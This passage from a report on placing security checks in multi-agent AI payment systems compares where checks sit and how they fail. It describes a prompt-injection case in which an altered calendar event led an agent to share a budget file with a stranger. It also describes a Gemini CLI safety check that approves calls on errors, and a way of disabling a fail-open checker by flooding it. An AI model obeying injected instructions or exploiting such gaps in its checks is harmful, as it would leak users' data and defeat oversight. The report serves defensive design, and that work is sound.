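| Orchestrator's plan | The full request and planned steps, but no final accounts | None that affects a later step | Unmeasured | One model call per job | Low: one check | Application owner |
| Handoff | The message and the rules for each role | A compromised sender, if the message itself breaks a rule | MAS-Guard: harmless-task score fell from 50.0% to 48.4% | About 5 ms for a phrase filter, longer for a model | Medium: rules for every role | Application owner |
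| Reviewing agent | The proposal and whatever evidence reaches it | The payment agent, if a gateway enforces the verdict on the exact order | 16% of harmless requests in one test, about 2% without its placeholder text | One model call per proposal | Medium: instructions and retesting | Application owner |
| Classifier at the tool call | The actual call and the user's messages | All agents, if the user's messages arrive unchanged | Claude Code: 0.4% of real calls, but 31.9% of authorised actions judged in vague tasks | One or two model calls for each call it judges | Medium: exceptions and retesting | Supplier, with additions by the operator |
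| Fixed rule in a tool wrapper | The exact call and the approval record | All agents, but not the tool | FORGE: task completion fell 21 points in one test and rose 7 in another | 40 ms in Shaw's test | High: lists, limits and approval records | Finance or security staff |
| Gateway with fixed rules | The call, the caller and any records it can look up | All agents, but not the tool | Similar to the wrapper | 92 ms in Shaw's test | High, but shared by many tools | Security staff |
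| Operating-system boundary | Files and network traffic, usually without tool names | Hostile agents, and tools that open a forbidden connection | Kairos: 42.7% of harmless tasks completed with the fixed policy alone, 85.1% with an oracle | About 2 ms per file operation | High: rules for each destination | Platform team |
| Person | Whatever the screen shows | All agents, if trusted software builds the screen | 8% to 14% of legitimate actions refused | 16 to 39 seconds, plus any wait | Low for rules, but uses up attention | User decides; operator designs the screen |
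| Bank | The final order, the account and any token | Everything in the company, if the bank asks the user directly | Unmeasured | The time the user takes to confirm | Low for the company | Bank |

Fixed rules are quick to run but take work to prepare. In *NOMOS* (2026), a language model compiles a written policy into rules. Compiling took 40 model calls for each version of the policy, and each decision then took about three microseconds with no model call. A model-based verifier made 347 calls over 250 simulated conversations, and task success did not differ significantly. Deriving a policy from each request takes more computation at run time, as the extra tokens in *MasDrift* showed.

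A model-based check needs upkeep too. Claude Code's documentation lists seven releases that added to the classifier's default blocks, and later versions relaxed some rules, such as the one against pushing code directly to a project's main branch. The model behind a check can also change without notice. When Yang requested one version of a judge, the provider supplied another in 50 of 112 batches, and usually the only sign was a field in the log. An operator should record the model's version with every verdict and repeat the tests when the version changes.

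### Checks across organisations

The bank in the invoice chain can't read the user's conversation with the agents. The company would have good reasons not to send it, since it may contain confidential details and the bank would need its own model to interpret it.

The two organisations can divide the work instead. The company compares the order with the user's approval, and the bank compares it with the account's limits and payment history. The checks use different evidence, so the bank may notice an unusual payee even if an attacker controls the company's entire chain. But if the bank accepts the company's signed token as its only evidence of intent, both checks depend on the same authorisation server. The user can remove that dependency by confirming the payment in the bank's own app.

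Information from another organisation causes a different problem, because a check may have no genuine version to compare it with. Liang and colleagues found that in all 19 AgentLure attacks that succeeded against SIEVE, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions. One user told the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event, which the attacker had changed to sharing a budget file with a stranger. SIEVE's second layer approved the sharing because it had no genuine version of the event for comparison.

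Liang and colleagues conclude that such cases need an "external trust anchor", meaning a source that the attacker could not have altered. For a vendor's new bank details, the anchor could be a signed invoice or a call to a phone number already on file.

Splitting the checks between the company and the bank also splits the policy between them. If the bank lowers a limit without telling the company, the company's check will approve payments that the bank refuses. The bank should therefore state which condition failed, so that the company can correct the order or ask the user instead of letting an agent guess.

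### When a checker is unavailable

A check may time out, crash or return an answer the software cannot read. The system must then either block the action (fail closed) or let it proceed (fail open).

Software can fail open without anyone noticing. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent, in which a model decides whether a tool call complies with a policy. Five of the six ways the check can finish allow the call, including an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request. Two later safeguards would block the call if the check reported an error, but the check returns an ordinary approval for every error.

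*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that stores a record of each decision before it answers. If the service cannot store the record, it returns an error. The software beside the agent then either refuses the call or lets it run and records that it was not checked, depending on the setting for that agent's role. The product's documentation recommends refusal for roles that must enforce a policy, but the default setting lets calls run.

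Shaw crashed the database, the cache and the decision service while agents made 17,810 calls. When an enforcing role was set to refuse calls during such failures, no call ran without a recorded approval. The permissive setting lets calls through instead. Because an overloaded service returned the same error as a broken one, an attacker might be able to switch off the check under that setting by flooding the service with requests.

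When checks fail closed, work stops if any checker is unavailable. A checker that is available 99.9% of the time would stop payments for about nine hours a year, and three whose outages never overlap would stop them for about 26 hours. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens what developers send to coding agents, accepts this kind of disruption because a false alarm is only an inconvenience, while leaked data can't be recovered. The same reasoning applies to a payment, which can usually wait a few hours.

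Some actions are more dangerous to delay than to allow. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, blocks ordinary actions when its checker fails but permits a short list of emergency actions, such as stopping or asking a person for help. For the invoice chain, this list could include cancelling a queued payment and revoking a token. Reading invoices and drafting a batch could also continue, because neither sends money.

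A timeout leaves some uncertainty about what has already happened. Across Shaw's wider set of fault tests, 3.6% of decisions arrived after the software had stopped waiting, so the record contained approvals for calls that may never have run. If the bank's reply was lost, the payment tool should check the status of the original order with the bank before trying again, or it may pay twice. If the order has not gone out, the tool should hold it until the checker responds. If the user's approval expires during the wait, the tool has to request a new one.
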